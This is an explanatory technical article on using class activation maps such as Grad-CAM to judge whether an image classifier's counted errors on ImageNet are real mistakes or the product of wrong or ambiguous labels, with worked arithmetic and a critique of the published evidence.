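# Using visualisations to tell image classifiers' mistakes from ambiguous labels

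## Why a counted error may not be the model's mistake

An image classifier is a program that identifies what an image shows by choosing from a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish", "laptop" or "suspension bridge". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of images that people have labelled. Researchers test a classifier on other labelled images and count how often its answer matches the label. The recorded class is the class the dataset gives for an image. The predicted class is the class the model scores highest. A counted error is an image for which the two differ.

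Guo (2026) points out in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that a model can be marked wrong because the label is wrong, since the count assumes the label is correct. Many photographs also have more than one correct name. A counted error may therefore mean that the model is wrong, that the label is wrong, or that both answers are defensible. One way to investigate is to highlight the regions of the picture that supported the model's answer and those that supported the label. How much this can settle depends on how errors are counted and where the labels came from.

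### From scores to a counted error

A classifying network ends in one number per class, the class score (or logit). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a class $c$ with score $s_c$,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a toy network with three classes gives "suspension bridge" a score of 5, "pier" a score of 4 and "canoe" a score of 1. The probabilities come out at about 72%, 27% and 1%. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, but it does make them compete. If the score for "pier" fell to 1, the probability of "suspension bridge" would rise to 96% although its own score had not moved. Nor can the network answer "both": the 27% for "pier" could reflect doubt about one object or the presence of two.

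Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the highest-scoring class equals the recorded class. Top-5 accuracy asks only that the recorded class be among the five highest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, write the corresponding error over $N$ images as

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is 0 if the model's $j$-th answer for image $i$ matches the recorded class and 1 if it does not. For top-5 error $j$ runs from 1 to 5, and for top-1 error only the first answer counts. The organisers allowed five answers because of pictures like one they describe with a strawberry and an apple in it and only "strawberry" on record, where an algorithm cannot know which fruit to name. The allowance has a price. On a picture with a single object it forgives up to four wrong answers, and Tsipras, Santurkar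 and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that it inflates accuracy there.

Researchers still report top-1 accuracy on ImageNet more often than any other figure, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). They usually compute it on the 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, because the organisers keep the test labels secret. The best model that Volkov and colleagues evaluated, EVA-02, matched the original label on 91.3% of the 48,114 validation images that show at least one ImageNet class, which leaves about 4,200 counted errors.

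### How each ImageNet photograph got one label

ImageNet began in 2009 as an attempt to illustrate most English nouns. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets from general to specific. The benchmark version, ImageNet-1k, uses 1,000 of these sets and grew out of a yearly contest that started in 2010. For the first contest, Russakovsky and colleagues report, the organisers drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they replaced 321, dropping "New Zealand beach" and others that are hard to locate within a picture. In 2012 they swapped 90 more for dog breeds, to test finer distinctions. The list has not changed since and includes 120 breeds. No selected class could be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy.

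The pictures came from Flickr and other search engines. For each class, the organisers searched for its WordNet synonyms, often adding a word from the parent category ("whippet dog"), and repeated the search in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. A picture could only be labelled with the class it was searched under, so a photograph returned for "whippet" was either added to the dataset as a whippet or left out.

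Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the results. They saw a grid of candidate images with the definition of one class, and ticked every image that contained an object of that class. They were told to disregard clutter, whether objects were partly hidden, and how many there were. An image was kept if enough workers agreed that it contained the class. The workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. Labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so each image kept its one label.

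The organisers later checked 1,500 test images themselves and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. The figure offers limited reassurance because any picture containing the recorded class passes such a check, whatever else it shows. Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators the same question about a range of plausible classes. Even when annotators perceived a single object, they often accepted as many as ten classes for it. They picked far fewer when they had to choose among the candidates side by side. The original workers' approval of a label was therefore weak evidence against any rival class, and the search query used to find an image largely determined its label.

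Duplicate images make the query's influence easy to see. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found 29 pairs of pixel-identical images within the validation set, and in every pair the two copies have different recorded classes. A classifier that gives identical images the same answer will therefore have at least 29 counted errors on these pairs, however good it is.

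The single label can also make an answer count as correct when it doesn't name the main object. Some photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, show a military uniform more prominently, and the annotators of Tsipras and colleagues named the uniform as the main object. Models still tended to answer "pickelhaube", probably because they had learned that uniforms are common in pictures of that class, while the helmets are rare in pictures of the uniform class.

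### What can lie behind a counted error

The clearest case is a label error, in which the recorded class applies to nothing in the image. Volkov and colleagues, who re-annotated the whole validation set, show a suspension bridge by a cliff whose recorded class is "pier". A model that correctly answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining mistakes of two strong models and found an image labelled "bee" that shows a bee-fly, a kind of fly. Even label errors can be debatable. Giunchiglia, Diao and Bagchi (2023), in *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement*, treat the label "acoustic guitar" on a guitar-shaped birthday cake as a careless mistake. The guidelines of Volkov and colleagues accept toys, drawings and other imitations as members of a class, so they might well allow that label.

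More often the label is correct, but other classes could also be defended. This is label ambiguity, and it occurs when an image shows several objects, when classes overlap, or when the image does not contain enough information to decide between classes. One photograph in the set is labelled "computer mouse", but it also shows a desk, a space bar, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade. All eight are ImageNet classes, and top-1 scoring accepts only the recorded one. Requiring the label to name the main object would not solve the problem, because people disagree about which object that is. Guo counts images of this kind as correctly labelled, so a count of "wrong labels" under that definition excludes them.

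Some images show a single object that fits more than one class name. ImageNet has a class "laptop" and a class "notebook computer". When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on the training images recorded as laptops, it labelled 36% "laptop" and 45% "notebook". ImageNet also separates "sunglasses" from "sunglass". WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses. The rule against ancestors did not prevent such overlaps, because it follows WordNet's tree rather than everyday usage. For example, an Indian elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", which is a separate class. Other class boundaries are vague. One model that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed labelled an unbaked bagel "bagel", but its recorded class was "dough".

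Other classes are distinct in nature, but few people can tell them apart. Volkov and colleagues changed one photograph's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a snake that has evolved to look almost the same. They confirmed the correction with a reverse image search, which traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. A lay reviewer with only the picture would have had little ground for calling the original label an error. In other cases no such evidence turns up. An expert who worked with Kisel and colleagues left some photographs of minks undecided because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden.

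Some pictures contain nothing that belongs to any of the available classes. Domestic ferrets have no class in ImageNet-1k, but the same expert found that they make up 80% of the validation images for "black-footed ferret", a different species that appears in just one of the 50. When a domestic ferret is alone in the picture, every possible answer is wrong, including the recorded label, so counting the model's answer as an error or a success is meaningless.

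The remaining case is a genuine model error, in which the predicted class does not apply to the image and a valid class was available. In clear examples from Vasudevan and colleagues, a model called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle and a stove a hamper. In another, the model answered "desktop computer" for a scene with a mouse, a desk and a monitor but no desktop computer. From the labels alone, that error looks the same as the correct answer of "desk" for the photograph described above, so telling them apart requires looking at the images. Genuine errors can also be forgivable. "Hamster" is the nearest available class for a chinchilla, which has no class of its own, but it was still an error because the model could have answered "syringe", the photograph's recorded class.

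### What an explanation map is for

Looking at the picture can show whether the model's answer is true, but not what in the picture led to that answer. The model might answer "desk" because of the desk itself or because of the keyboard on it, since keyboards usually stand on desks. An explanation map is a heatmap over the image that is meant to show which regions raised the score for one chosen class.

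The user chooses which class to map, so one picture can yield many maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a widely used method of that name, shows a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map for "boxer" covers the dog and the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat. For a counted error, it is natural to make one map for the recorded class and one for the predicted class. In the desk photograph, a map for "computer mouse" on the mouse and a map for "desk" on the desk would suggest that the model had responded to a second real object. For the misnamed bridge, the two maps might well mark the same span. They would not show which name is right, because that depends on what is in the picture and the maps reflect only the model's scores.

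Selvaraju and colleagues drew such pairs for images that VGG-16, an older network, had misclassified. They concluded that some of the failures came from ambiguities in ImageNet itself, and that some predictions that seemed unreasonable had reasonable explanations. Their evidence is a few example images, with no count of how common such cases are. They note that an earlier project, HOGgles, had made the same observation.

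HOGgles dealt with object detectors, which search a picture for things of a given kind. Many detectors of the time used HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients) instead of raw pixels. These features replace each small patch of the picture with a summary of the directions in which its brightness changes. In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, the preprint of the HOGgles paper, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) wanted to know why a detector had reported a car where the photograph showed none, so they worked backwards from the features to a picture. Many pictures share the same HOG summary, so the original cannot be recovered exactly. Their preferred method learned two matched sets of building blocks, one for HOG features and one for image patches. It described the features as a mixture of the first set and combined the matching image patches in the same proportions.

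The resulting drawing showed a car. Other confident false alarms, including a bus labelled as a chair and cherries labelled as a person, also looked like the objects the detector had reported when drawn this way. The team concluded that "the features are to blame", and that more data or a better learning algorithm was unlikely to remove these errors. A further test supports this conclusion. People who saw only the drawings did about as well as the detector at recognising cars and slightly better at chairs, but they were almost perfect with the original chair patches, so the features had evidently discarded information that people use.

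The drawings were hard to interpret. Crowd workers choosing from 20 categories correctly named the object in a drawing 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the standard diagram of HOG features and 5% for guessing. People did slightly worse than the detector at recognising human figures, which Vondrick and colleagues put down to a tendency to see people in abstract drawings.

*Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, also applied the method to the internal features of neural networks. These drawings show what the features retain of a picture, regardless of class. An explanation map is instead tied to a single class score, so a reader can compare the map for the recorded class with the map for the predicted one.

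## Computing a map for each of the two classes

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, turns one class score into one heatmap, so a pair of maps takes two runs. Selvaraju and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image and store the results in grids of numbers called feature maps. A high number means that the map's learned pattern, such as a wheel or a patch of fur, is strongly present at that position. Later layers combine simple patterns into larger parts of objects, and their grids are coarser. In VGG-16, each feature map of the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so for the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels, one cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels.

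Grad-CAM normally uses this last convolutional layer because its features respond to recognisable parts of objects and still have positions in the image. The fully connected layers that follow in VGG-16 discard those positions. When Selvaraju and colleagues tried progressively earlier layers, the maps became worse at locating the object.

### From one class score to one heatmap

The user first chooses a class $c$. Grad-CAM then computes the gradient of the class's score before softmax, $s_c$, with respect to every cell of every feature map. The gradient $\partial s_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score changes as the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $A^k$ increases. One backward pass through the last layers of the network computes all these gradients.

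When the gradients are computed from the scores instead of the probabilities, the same region can support both classes. Softmax makes each probability depend on the scores of all the classes, so its gradient does too. In a network with only two classes, anything that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the two sets of gradients would be exact negatives of each other.

Grad-CAM then averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

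$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that more of pattern $k$ would, on average, raise the score for class $c$. A negative weight means that it would lower the score. The method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right), \qquad \text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$$

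The result is a grid as coarse as the feature maps, with only 196 values for VGG-16. Software enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels by blending neighbouring cells. This blending gives a typical heatmap its soft outlines. The software then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and lays them over the photograph as colours.

To compute the second map, the user repeats the procedure with the other class's score. The image, the network and the feature maps stay the same, so one forward pass is enough for both maps. Changing the score changes only the gradients and the weights $\alpha_k^c$. Any difference between the two maps therefore comes from how the network weights the same features for each class.

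Maps for two classes can cover different parts of the same building. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises, to draw maps for the five highest-scoring classes of a photograph whose recorded class is "dome". The map for "dome" covers the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

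### Two classes on a four-cell grid

A toy network shows the arithmetic. Suppose that its last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first pattern appears in the upper left with strength 4, and the second appears in the lower right with strength 4:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average. A linear layer then computes each class's score by multiplying these averages by that class's weights and adding the results. In an example with two feature maps, both averages are 1, and the weights are (3, −1) for the recorded class and (−1, 4) for the predicted class. The recorded class scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the predicted class scores −1 + 4 = 3, so the image is counted as an error.

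In such a network, raising one cell by 1 raises the average by only 1/4. The gradient is the class weight divided by 4 in every cell, and so is Grad-CAM's weight. This common factor disappears when the software rescales the map, so it is simpler to use the class weights themselves, as CAM does. The weighted sums, before the removal of negative values, are

$$M^{\text{recorded}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{predicted}} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

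After the negative values are removed, the map for the recorded class marks only the upper left cell, and the map for the predicted class marks only the lower right. The desk photograph described earlier might produce maps like these.

If both patterns are instead in the upper left cell, still with strength 4, and the weights are (3, 1) for the recorded class and (2, 3) for the predicted class, the scores are 4 and 5. The upper left cell holds 4 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 16 in the map for the recorded class and 4 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 20 in the map for the predicted class, and every other cell holds 0. After the software divides each map by its own maximum, the two maps are identical, with 1 in the upper left cell and 0 everywhere else.

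The predicted class leads by one point in both examples, so softmax over the two classes would give it 73% and the recorded class 27%. The two maps do not overlap in the first example, but they coincide in the second. In the second example, the network scored the predicted class higher because of the second pattern, which adds 3 points to that class and 1 to the recorded class. The first pattern adds more to the recorded class. Both patterns occupy the same cell, so no map of locations could show how each one affected the scores.

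### Why the map adds up to the score

The averages of the toy maps are worth checking. In the first example, 12 − 4 = 8, and 8 divided by four cells is 2, the score of the recorded class. For the predicted class, 16 − 4 = 12 and the average is 3, again the score. This happens for every image and every class in a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. The score of such a network is

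$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) + b_c$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight of feature $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class, its bias. Since the expression contains only sums and multiplications by constants, the order of the sums does not matter:

$$s_c - b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}$$

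The inner sum is the map before negative values are removed, so its average equals the class score minus the bias. Descriptions of this identity differ by a scaling factor. Zhou and colleagues pool by adding instead of averaging and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the score. Grad-CAM's weights include the factor $1/Z$, so its map sums to the score minus the bias if negative values are kept.

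In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) confirmed that the two methods are equivalent on a trained DenseNet-121, a network of this type. After correcting for the constant factor, they found that the class activation map matched the gradient-based Grad-CAM map to within 0.00002 on eight radiographs, where the peak value was about 31. They describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence already summarised in the score.

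The map for a class uses the same features and weights as the score for that class, so a bright, well-placed map for the predicted class is not additional evidence that the class is right. If the network has learned to mistake bee-flies for bees, the features that give a bee-fly a high "bee" score will also make the "bee" map bright over the fly.

The map shows where the evidence lies, which the score does not. If the second pattern in the first toy example moved from the lower right to the upper right, both averages would still be 1 and the scores would still be 2 and 3, but the bright cell for the predicted class would move with it. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a statistic based on the location of the evidence is therefore not redundant with the score. Whether location helps to identify errors cannot be derived from the algebra and has to be tested empirically.

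The identity also depends on the network's final layers. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and other networks and retrain them with average pooling, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM avoids the retraining, but the identity need not hold for its map in the original VGG-16. Draelos and Carin (2020) explain in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this is because Grad-CAM averages the gradients. With average pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging loses nothing. When a fully connected layer follows the feature maps directly, each cell has its own weight, and averaging loses the differences between them.

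In a small example, one feature map has strength 4 in the upper left and lower right cells and 0 in the other two. The layer weights the occupied cells by 3 and −1 and the empty cells by 0, so the score is 12 − 4 = 8. The average gradient is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM assigns both occupied cells 4 × 0.5 = 2 and marks them as equally supportive, although the lower right cell lowered the score. Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps. Here it gives 12 and −4, which sum to the score. They prove this property for networks that end in a single fully connected layer. VGG-16 has three, with nonlinear steps between them, so the proof does not cover it.

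### What the finished pictures leave out

The identity holds for the map before the software removes negative values and rescales the rest. The displayed picture has gone through both steps, and each discards information that matters for a counted error.

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes. They tested this choice by drawing a box around the brightest region of the map and comparing it with the position of the labelled object. The error rate, which also counts images with the wrong predicted class, was 60% with the removal and 75% without it. This is good evidence that the step helps to locate objects, but weaker evidence that it helps to compare classes. Ignoring the sign of every gradient lowered the error slightly further, to 58%, even though the sign distinguishes support from opposition. Selvaraju and colleagues also note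 that most ImageNet images contain only one class of object, so the test does not fully measure how well a map distinguishes classes.

The opposing evidence may be the reason for the error. In the first toy example, the second pattern lowers the recorded class's score by one point. Without that reduction, the two classes would have tied at 3, but the finished map for the recorded class doesn't show the reduction. The table shows three possible sets of weights for a class, applied to the feature maps from that example.

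| Weights | Class score | Upper left before removal | Lower right before removal | Finished map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 2 | 12 | −4 | 1 in the upper left, 0 elsewhere |
| (5, −3) | 2 | 20 | −12 | 1 in the upper left, 0 elsewhere |
| (0.1, −1) | −0.9 | 0.4 | −4 | 1 in the upper left, 0 elsewhere |

After rescaling, all three classes have the same map. A class with weights (5, −3) has stronger support in the upper left than the predicted class has anywhere, 20 against 16, and loses only because of the lower right. A class with weights (0.1, −1) has almost no support and a negative score, but rescaling makes that support as bright as the strongest evidence in the image. Almost any class produces a vivid map if one cell is slightly positive, so brightness cannot indicate how close the class came to winning.

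The usual rescaling formula removes a little more. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, give it as

$$L_{\text{display}} = \frac{L - \min(L)}{\max(L) - \min(L)}$$

Rescaling a map to the range 0 to 1 turns the values 10, 10, 10 and 12 into 0, 0, 0 and 1. This removes support that is spread evenly over the image, so a region with slightly more support than the rest looks like the only evidence for the class.

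Some of these losses are easy to avoid. Dividing both maps by the same number keeps their relative strength, so the two identical pictures from the second toy example would have brightnesses of 0.8 and 1. A second colour can show the negative cells, and printing the two class scores beside the maps shows when one of the classes was an unlikely prediction. None of these changes separates two patterns in the same cell.

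### Adding fine detail with Guided Grad-CAM

A coarse map can show where a cat is without making clear why the network answered "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combine Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Guided backpropagation starts from a chosen unit of the network, such as a class score, and works backwards through every layer to the pixels.

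It differs from an ordinary gradient in how it treats the ReLU steps inside the network, which set negative values to zero on the way forward. On the way back, an ordinary gradient stops at any ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also stops wherever the arriving signal is itself negative. If $a$ is the input that the ReLU received and $R$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal that continues downwards is

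$$R' = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } a > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, if $a$ is 2 and $R$ is −3, an ordinary gradient passes on −3 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. The rule blocks the signal through units that would lower the activation under study. This leaves a sharp picture of edges and textures, though Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is no longer a true gradient.

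The sharpness comes at the expense of the comparison between classes. In the photograph of a dog and a cat, the guided backpropagation pictures for "boxer" and "tiger cat" look almost the same. Guided Grad-CAM therefore enlarges the Grad-CAM map to image size and multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel:

$$G^c = B^c \odot \text{enlarge}(L^c)$$

where $B^c$ is the guided backpropagation picture for class $c$ and $\odot$ stands for multiplication of matching pixels. Wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, the product is zero too. For "tiger cat", the result shows the stripes, ears and eyes of the cat, and the dog disappears.

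Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class such a picture explained. They chose photographs with exactly two kinds of labelled object, made a picture for each kind, and asked 43 crowd workers which of the two each picture depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. The multiplication helped, but workers still misidentified the class almost four times in ten, even though the two classes were separate objects.

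Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM for the misclassified VGG-16 images mentioned earlier. Nearly all of the difference between its pictures for the two classes comes from the coarse Grad-CAM factor, because the detailed factor hardly changes between classes. When the two Grad-CAM maps coincide, as in the second toy example, the two Guided Grad-CAM pictures will also be nearly the same. Fine fur or stripes in both pictures would then not show that the network used those details to choose between the classes.

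### Other ways to draw the pair

Many later methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but change the weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much removing it changes the class score. LayerCAM weights each cell by its own positive gradient instead of averaging gradients over the whole map, so it can use the finer grids of earlier layers.

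Other methods do without feature maps and assign importance to pixels or regions directly.

- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the class score falls.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often plain black, to the real image, and multiplies each total by how much that pixel changed.
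- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) blanks out random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model that predicts the class score from the regions left visible.
- SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) gives each pixel or region its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which one could add the regions to the image.

All of these methods can explain either class. An occlusion or LIME run scores every class for each altered image, so both maps can be computed from the same set of altered images. Occlusion also retains evidence against a class, which Grad-CAM's removal step deletes. If covering a region raises the score of the recorded class, that region was counting against it, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that such regions may contain a competing class. Occlusion requires choosing a patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues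 tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth results.

SmoothGrad is more an addition to other methods than a method of its own. *SmoothGrad* (2017) applies the same averaging to integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and reports more coherent pictures for both. Integrated gradients has an identity similar to CAM's. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, the values of all pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the photograph is the same in both images, so it always receives zero, even if it belongs to a pupil or a computer screen that the network relied on.

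*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, contains an early comparison of rival classes. It uses LIME to explain the top three classes that Google's Inception network predicted for one photograph: "electric guitar" (32%), "acoustic guitar" (24%) and "Labrador" (21%). The guitar was acoustic, but the regions supporting "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds have. The paper treats this as a sign that the network was not behaving unreasonably.

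Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing far too many combinations of regions, so software estimates them. Chapagai and colleagues used 100 samples for each SHAP explanation and replaced missing content with content from 50 other radiographs. They used 1,000 altered images for each LIME explanation. Because both methods require so much computation, they ran them on at most 500 radiographs per hospital. They computed Grad-CAM maps for the full test sets of more than 25,000.

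The methods can disagree about which regions matter. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several of them with occlusion on 2,510 images. The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation, where 1 means the same ordering of regions and 0 means no relation. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two. Because even the Grad-CAM correlation is low, a pair of Grad-CAM maps and a pair of occlusion maps for the same error may look quite different.

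### What changes for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, instead of computing convolutional feature maps. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with information from all the others. The standard version adds a class token that corresponds to no patch, and the final layer computes the class scores from this token alone.

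To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, the user has to build a substitute for the feature maps. Chapagai and colleagues worked with radiographs 320 pixels wide, which their transformer divided into a 20 × 20 grid of patches, each represented by a token of 768 numbers. They left out the class token and arranged the other 400 tokens in the order of their patches. The first number of every token then forms one 20 × 20 grid, the second forms another, and so on. They weighted these grids using the gradients, added them and removed negative values, as in Grad-CAM, except that they summed the gradients instead of averaging them, which changes only the scale.

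Choosing the layer is harder than in a convolutional network. Chapagai and colleagues took the tokens as they enter the last self-attention step. After that step, the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token, so the gradients of the score with respect to them are zero. Wall and colleagues found that maps weighted by these gradients can be nearly blank at the final layer. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible.

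A bright cell is also harder to interpret. By the later layers, self-attention has mixed information from the whole image into every token, so a token may reflect evidence from outside its own patch. If the network computes the class score from a class token, the map also doesn't add up to that score. It does add up in transformers that average their patch tokens instead and pass the average directly to a linear layer, but each token may still reflect evidence from outside its patch.

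Wall and colleagues list six places within each layer where a user could take the numbers from, and two ways of weighting them. For ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, these choices give well over 100 possible maps for the same image and class. Wall and colleagues drew the maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps mainly highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like a negative of the expected map.

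A difference between two maps reflects the two classes only if both maps use the same layer, the same numbers and the same weighting. Readers often cannot check this. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that had made one. The sample covers two groups of conferences and one journal, so the shares may differ elsewhere. But Wall and colleagues also describe a general danger that researchers can pick the most convincing map, knowingly or not, without readers being able to tell.

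A common shortcut is to display the attention weights, which measure how much the class token draws on each patch. These weights do not depend on the class being explained, so the maps for the two classes would be identical. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) observes that many explanation methods have this defect in practice, even for images with several objects, and proposes a method for transformers that is designed to produce a different map for each class.

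Grad-CAM starts from a class score, but on transformers it may still point to the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues compared its maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn around 520 findings in chest images. The map's brightest point fell inside the outline for 58% of the findings with the convolutional network and 38% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 89% of the time. The two networks were about equally accurate at the hospital where they were trained, so the gap between their maps probably comes more from how well Grad-CAM suits each design than from how well each network recognises disease.

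## Reading the two maps side by side

From images that VGG-16 misclassified, Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that some failures come from ambiguities in ImageNet and that unreasonable-looking predictions can have reasonable explanations. They published four of these images, and for each one readers can compare the Guided Grad-CAM pictures for the recorded class and the predicted class.

### Four mistakes by VGG-16

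The first image is labelled "volcano", but the network predicted "sandbar". The prediction came from the foreground, while the map for "volcano" marks the volcano itself. For the second image, the labelled class was not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. For the third, the network predicted "syringe", which people would struggle to explain without seeing the map, according to the caption in the workshop version of the paper. The caption groups the fourth image with the third as mistakes that are reasonable but not obviously so.

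The same caption attributes all four errors partly to class ambiguity. The caption in a later version of the paper drops the mention of ambiguity and calls the mistakes justifiable once the reader has seen the maps. It also lists two images whose recorded class was missing from the top five, where the earlier caption listed one.

The change matters because an explanation can make a wrong answer understandable without making it defensible. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes answered "rope bridge" for a picture with no rope in it, and the features that counted most towards the answer were water and a bridge. The syringe image could be a similar case. A map can point to the object that led to "syringe", but someone has to look at that object to decide whether it is one. Likewise, both answers are defensible if there is a real sandbar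 in front of the volcano, but the network made an error if there is only a shoreline that resembles one.

Selvaraju and colleagues do not say how they chose the four images, how many others they inspected or how many fitted either conclusion. They also report no independent check of the labels. They give VGG-16's top-1 error on the ImageNet validation set as about 30%, or some 15,000 images counted as errors. Four examples can show that some of these errors are ambiguous, but not whether such errors are common.

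The workshop caption also says that the network "knows" where the volcano is. Another experiment in the Grad-CAM paper gives some reason for caution about that word. VGG-16 had given the photograph of a dog and a cat probabilities of 0.4 for "boxer" and 0.2 for the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the photograph's pixels imperceptibly until the network gave "airliner" a probability of 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$ and that of "tiger cat" to less than $10^{-16}$, but the Grad-CAM maps for these two classes still marked the dog and the cat.

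They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such tampering. It also means that the map for the recorded class can be well placed even when the network gives that class almost no probability. The volcano map therefore doesn't show that "volcano" was close to being the network's top prediction.

### How much the evaluations support

The evidence for the method comes from two studies with crowd workers and a comparison with occlusion. In the first study, described earlier, workers matched 61% of Guided Grad-CAM pictures to the right class, against 44% for guided backpropagation. They had only two options, according to the workshop version, so guessing would have given 50%. Because guided backpropagation did worse than guessing, it is more informative to compare Guided Grad-CAM with chance, which it beat by 11 points. Each method had 90 pictures with nine ratings each, so the Guided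 Grad-CAM result corresponds to 496 correct answers out of 810.

This is fair evidence that the visualisations carry some information about the chosen class, but weaker evidence that they help diagnose errors. The two categories in a photograph, such as a horse and a person, usually occupy different places. The study did not test two classes competing for one object, where a reader of paired maps needs the most help. It also did not select for photographs that a network had misclassified.

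In the second study, Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers visualisations from both networks and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation visualisations hardly change from one class to another, so the workers were probably responding largely to something other than class-specific evidence, perhaps how cleanly the visualisations outlined the object.

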